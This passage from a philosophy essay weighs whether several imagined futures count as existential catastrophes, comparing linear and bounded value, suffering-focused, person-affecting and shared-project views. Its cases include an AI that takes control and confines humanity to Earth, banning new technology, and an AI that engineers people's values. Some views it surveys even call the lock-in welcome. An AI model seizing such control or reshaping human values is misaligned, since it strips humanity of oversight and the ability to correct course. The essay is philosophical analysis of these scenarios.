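The quality of each life doesn't settle how much it matters that there could have been far more lives. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes Common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, war has ended, nature has recovered and science continues to advance. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that, to common sense, this future has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible one. Their own intuition is that a 0.1 percent chance of even the best possible future, with a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction, would not be better than a guarantee of Common-sense utopia.

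This intuition about the gamble implies only that the utopia is worth at least a thousandth of the best future. A future worth 1 percent of the best would also be preferable to the gamble, even though 99 percent of the attainable value would be lost. To show that Common-sense utopia has half the value of the best future, one would have to prefer it to an even chance of the best future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that it is not intuitively obvious that we should reject "easy eutopia", the view that a wide range of futures are nearly as good as the best, since rejecting it means preferring such gambles to many futures that seem wonderful.

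The Earthbound civilization also lacks some of the utopia's attractions. It has a hundredth as many people at any time, its technology does not advance, and nobody can leave. Someone could therefore think Common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be and still rate the Earthbound civilization much lower.

### Linear and bounded value

On a linear view, twice as many equally good lives are worth twice as much. The 10¹⁶ lives in the Earthbound case are then worth only 10⁻³⁶ times as much as the 10⁵² lives that Bostrom thinks computers could support. So even a one-in-10³⁵ chance of those 10⁵² lives, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed Earthbound civilization. Many people find this fanatical, which is one of the main reasons to consider a view on which value has an upper limit.

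Suppose that N good lives are worth N/(N + k), where k is the number of lives needed to reach half of the maximum value of 1. If k is 10¹⁵, the Earthbound civilization is worth 10¹⁶/(1.1 × 10¹⁶), or 91 percent of the maximum. Everything that humanity could have done in space would add only another 9 percentage points. But the result depends on k:

| Lives needed to reach half the maximum (k) | Value of the Earthbound civilization |
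|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 91% |
| 10¹⁶ | 50% |
| 10¹⁷ | 9% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.01% |

The idea of an upper limit does not determine what k should be. MacAskill and Assadi note that the limit cannot be so low that humanity has nearly reached it, because protecting the far future would then gain little. That still leaves a wide range of possible values. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far, and even with k at 10¹⁵ their lives would add up to only 0.01 percent of the maximum.

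Bounded views also make the value of one civilization depend on who else exists. Suppose 10²⁰ equally good lives have already been lived on distant planets. With k at 10¹⁵, the universe's value is already very close to the maximum. The Earthbound civilization would add about a billionth of the maximum value, and 10⁵² lives would add about a hundred-thousandth. The Earthbound civilization therefore achieves only 0.01 percent of what humanity could have added, instead of 91 percent. It seems absurd that aliens whom nobody will ever meet could turn a contented Earth into an existential catastrophe. If there are enough of these aliens, a bounded view gives nearly the same verdict as a linear one, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch.

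One could instead limit only the value of the difference humanity makes, and ignore the aliens. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can favor one prospect over another that stochastically dominates it, meaning that the rejected prospect offers better odds of a good universe. It is hard to see why anyone who cared how good the universe was would choose that way.

Bounded views have even more trouble with suffering. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which a huge number of beings live very long lives of excruciating pain. Making this future ten times larger seems to make it many times worse, even though making a utopia ten times larger may not seem to make it ten times better. If so, there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad it can be.

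A contented lock-in would look excellent on such a view. It could already be near the upper limit, and by keeping everyone on Earth it would prevent anyone from filling 10²² star systems with suffering. But the same view may imply that extinction is better than an open future. MacAskill and Assadi estimate that if Common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, humanity's survival would be bad in expectation once the chance of the worst open future exceeded about one in 10²². Few people who like bounded views because they fit common sense will want to accept this.

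### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than most

The mature civilization already has very many minds, so its value depends more on what it does with its resources. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. They discuss Extremity of the Best, the claim that the best uses of resources are worth more than a thousand times as much as the other good uses a civilization is likely to make of them. If this is true, a civilization of happy minds that never produces valorium has probably lost nearly all the value it could have had.

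Some reports of extreme experiences support the claim. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that, for a few seconds of the happiness he felt during his epilepsy, one could give up ten years of life. In a survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that Russell or Dostoevsky would have made the trade, and a ratio of two is far below a thousand.

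One piece of evidence on the other side is that people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. But even if pleasure follows this pattern within each kind of experience, some kinds could still be vastly better than others. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but that holding a baby may be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

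A gamble tests this more directly. Suppose you could choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble that gives you a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that feel neutral. MacAskill and Assadi think the guaranteed years are better, or at least not clearly worse, which suggests that the best possible experience is not a thousand times better than the best that people have now. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Evolution gave humans intense pain but no equally intense joy, because an animal can die in minutes and nothing that quick can help its reproduction as much as death harms it. Minds with a different origin might feel joy as intense as the worst human pain.

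MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, but they argue that a civilization is not necessarily likely to choose a worthless arrangement of matter just because almost all possible arrangements are worthless. General Motors makes cars, even though almost no possible arrangements of matter are cars. Founders who set out to create happy minds might likewise have come fairly close to what is best.

### A single moral flaw

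Founders who get most things right might still lose most of the value through a single mistake. *No easy eutopia* argues that such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often these were not obviously wrong even to the victims. Many moral views also imply that a catastrophe is happening now, though they disagree about what it is. Defenders of animals point to factory farms, opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to millions of children who die of preventable diseases.

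A rich and contented civilization could have similar flaws. It might treat digital minds as property, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or fill space with nearly identical happy lives when variety is part of what makes life valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they are highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". The shaped-preferences case is similar, except that an AI does the engineering.

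They model the danger by scoring a future from 0 to 1 on several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and multiplying the scores. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. With five independent factors and every score equally likely, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than 99.9 percent of the others is worth about 0.48.

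Suppose the founders of the mature civilization achieve 0.9 on four of these factors but only 0.05 on the fifth. Their civilization is worth about 0.033, which is 93 percent less than 0.48 but slightly more than the average future. Locking in a flawed future may therefore lose little expected value, because an open future would probably have been flawed too. The loss would be large if an open civilization was likely to find and correct its flaws. The model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that nobody makes a serious effort to reach the best outcomes.

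### Suffering-focused views

Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on some of these views, settling other star systems widely might be a catastrophe however people went about it, and the best outcome might be to leave most of the accessible universe as a nature preserve. An AI that kept a billion contented people on Earth would come close to achieving this, so someone with such a view could welcome the Earthbound case as an existential eucatastrophe.

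People who prioritize preventing suffering might still have reservations about a contented, fixed civilization. If wild animals go on suffering for a billion years, human contentment may not make up for it. On the strictest version of this view, where happiness counts for nothing, a painless end to all life on Earth would be better still. A technologically mature civilization is more worrying, because its population would be so large that even a tiny proportion of miserable minds would be an enormous number.

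More moderate views do not favor the lock-in so easily. MacAskill tentatively estimates that, allowing for moral uncertainty, bads like suffering should count about four to ten times as much as goods like happiness. Suppose suffering counts ten times as much, and every life is either happy or miserable, with equal intensity. A future is then good overall if fewer than one life in eleven is miserable. On a linear view, a large open future with a share of miserable lives well below that would be far better than the Earthbound civilization, despite containing vastly more suffering.

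### Person-affecting views

According to person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist because humanity stayed on Earth are not worse off, so the 10⁵² missing lives do not count as a loss. The lock-in does not make most of the Earthbound people worse off either, because if history had gone differently, other people would have been born instead of them.

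The people most likely to have lost something are those who were alive when the AI took control. Bostrom points out that the very long lives that mature technology might allow matter even on person-affecting views. If that technology would have arrived within thirty years, the lock-in may have deprived billions of people of thousands of years of life each. If it was three centuries away, they would all have died before it arrived, so losing it would have harmed nobody. A person-affecting view would then give little reason to call the Earthbound case a catastrophe.

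### Humanity's future as a shared project

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, proposes a different basis for caring about the future of humanity, which he describes as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects" that people generally share. It includes the hope for a better society, the search for knowledge, the development of artistic traditions, and people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren. Adams thinks the shape of human history matters in itself, beyond the quality of life at any one time, much as the shape of a person's life matters beyond each experience in it. If this is right, we cannot judge a civilization only by whether its present members are content.

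Bostrom concludes that Adams would have a strong reason to avoid existential catastrophes, since they would end the project or drastically limit it. But the Earthbound case may do neither. The civilization has excellent continuity, with millions of generations raising children in a recognizably human world. The AI blocks new technology, but it need not block new poetry, mathematics or political reforms, and a billion people are enough to carry these on. The ban would end any inquiry that depends on new instruments and any hope of going beyond Earth. Someone who shared Adams's view could regret this without thinking that most of the project was gone.

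The other cases may be worse by this standard. In the mature case, the founders' fixed values may prevent later generations from rethinking what a just society requires. In the shaped-preferences case, the AI has replaced parents and traditions in passing on values, so its people may be carrying out the AI's project instead of humanity's. The open-door civilization is free to continue the whole project, but its members have lost interest in some of the most ambitious parts.

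### Averaging over theories of value

Since nobody knows which theory of value is correct, one could average across theories. Suppose we give equal weight to the linear view and the bounded view with k at 10¹⁵, and score extinction as 0 and the best future as 1 on both. The Earthbound civilization scores almost 0 on the linear view and 0.91 on the bounded view, for an average of about 0.45. It therefore loses about 55 percent of the best future's value, which makes it an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50 percent loss but not if it is 90 percent.

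But scoring the best future as 1 on both views was arbitrary. We could instead assume that the two views agree on how good it is to add one happy life today. The best future is then worth about 10¹⁵ such lives on the bounded view and 10⁵² on the linear view. The linear view dominates the average, and the Earthbound civilization is again worth almost nothing compared with the best future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible to fix the scores by the best future, because the influence of the linear view would then depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have made the linear view a billion times less important in decisions about effects of a known size. But making the theories agree on the value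 of one life is also a problem, because it gives the most influence to whichever theory puts the most at stake, so a more extreme theory can always outweigh the others.

### Keeping options open

Bostrom argues that because our understanding of value may be badly confused, we should preserve and improve our ability to recognize what is valuable and steer toward it. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair. The rocket could burn just enough fuel to hover, but it would crash when the fuel ran out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and reach space. The Earthbound civilization is like the hovering rocket, since it would last a billion years and then end when the Sun made the planet uninhabitable. Ideally, Bostrom would even like humanity to acquire the means to end its own existence, so that it could do so in the fairly unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favored it.

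He also gives an example of how uncertainty about value can give people a reason to act. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effects. If we are unsure whether biodiversity matters for its own sake, but sure that losing it would do no good, we have a reason to prevent the loss. The founders of the mature civilization are in the same position if leaving out the uncertain good gains them nothing. But founders usually gain something from a lock-in, such as protection against war, and they have to weigh that gain against the chance that they are wrong about what matters.

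Suppose the future is worth 100 under the right values and 5 under the wrong ones, and a group of founders has a 10 percent chance of having the right values. If they fix their values permanently, the expected value is 14.5. If they leave the question open, humanity has a 60 percent chance of eventually settling on the right values, and the expected value is 62. Fixing their values now therefore loses 77 percent of the expected value.

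Suppose they fix their values anyway and happen to be right, so their descendants live in the best possible future. Judged by what the founders knew, the lock-in was still an existential catastrophe under the expected-value definition with a 50 percent threshold. Under Bostrom's definition it was not, because humanity has lost none of its potential for desirable development. But he counts a situation as an existential risk if people reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if the outcome is not in fact bad. He could therefore say that the founders took an existential risk and were lucky. The argument from uncertainty is an objection to their decision, not to the civilization that resulted from it.

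The civilization also falls short under some theories of value. If the search for philosophical understanding is part of what makes humanity's future worthwhile, as Adams suggests, then ending the search is a loss even if the founders already had the right answer. People who hold the right values because an AI fixed them may also have less valuable lives than people who worked them out themselves. But if these losses are serious enough, the founders did not have the right values, because the right values would have required leaving the question open.
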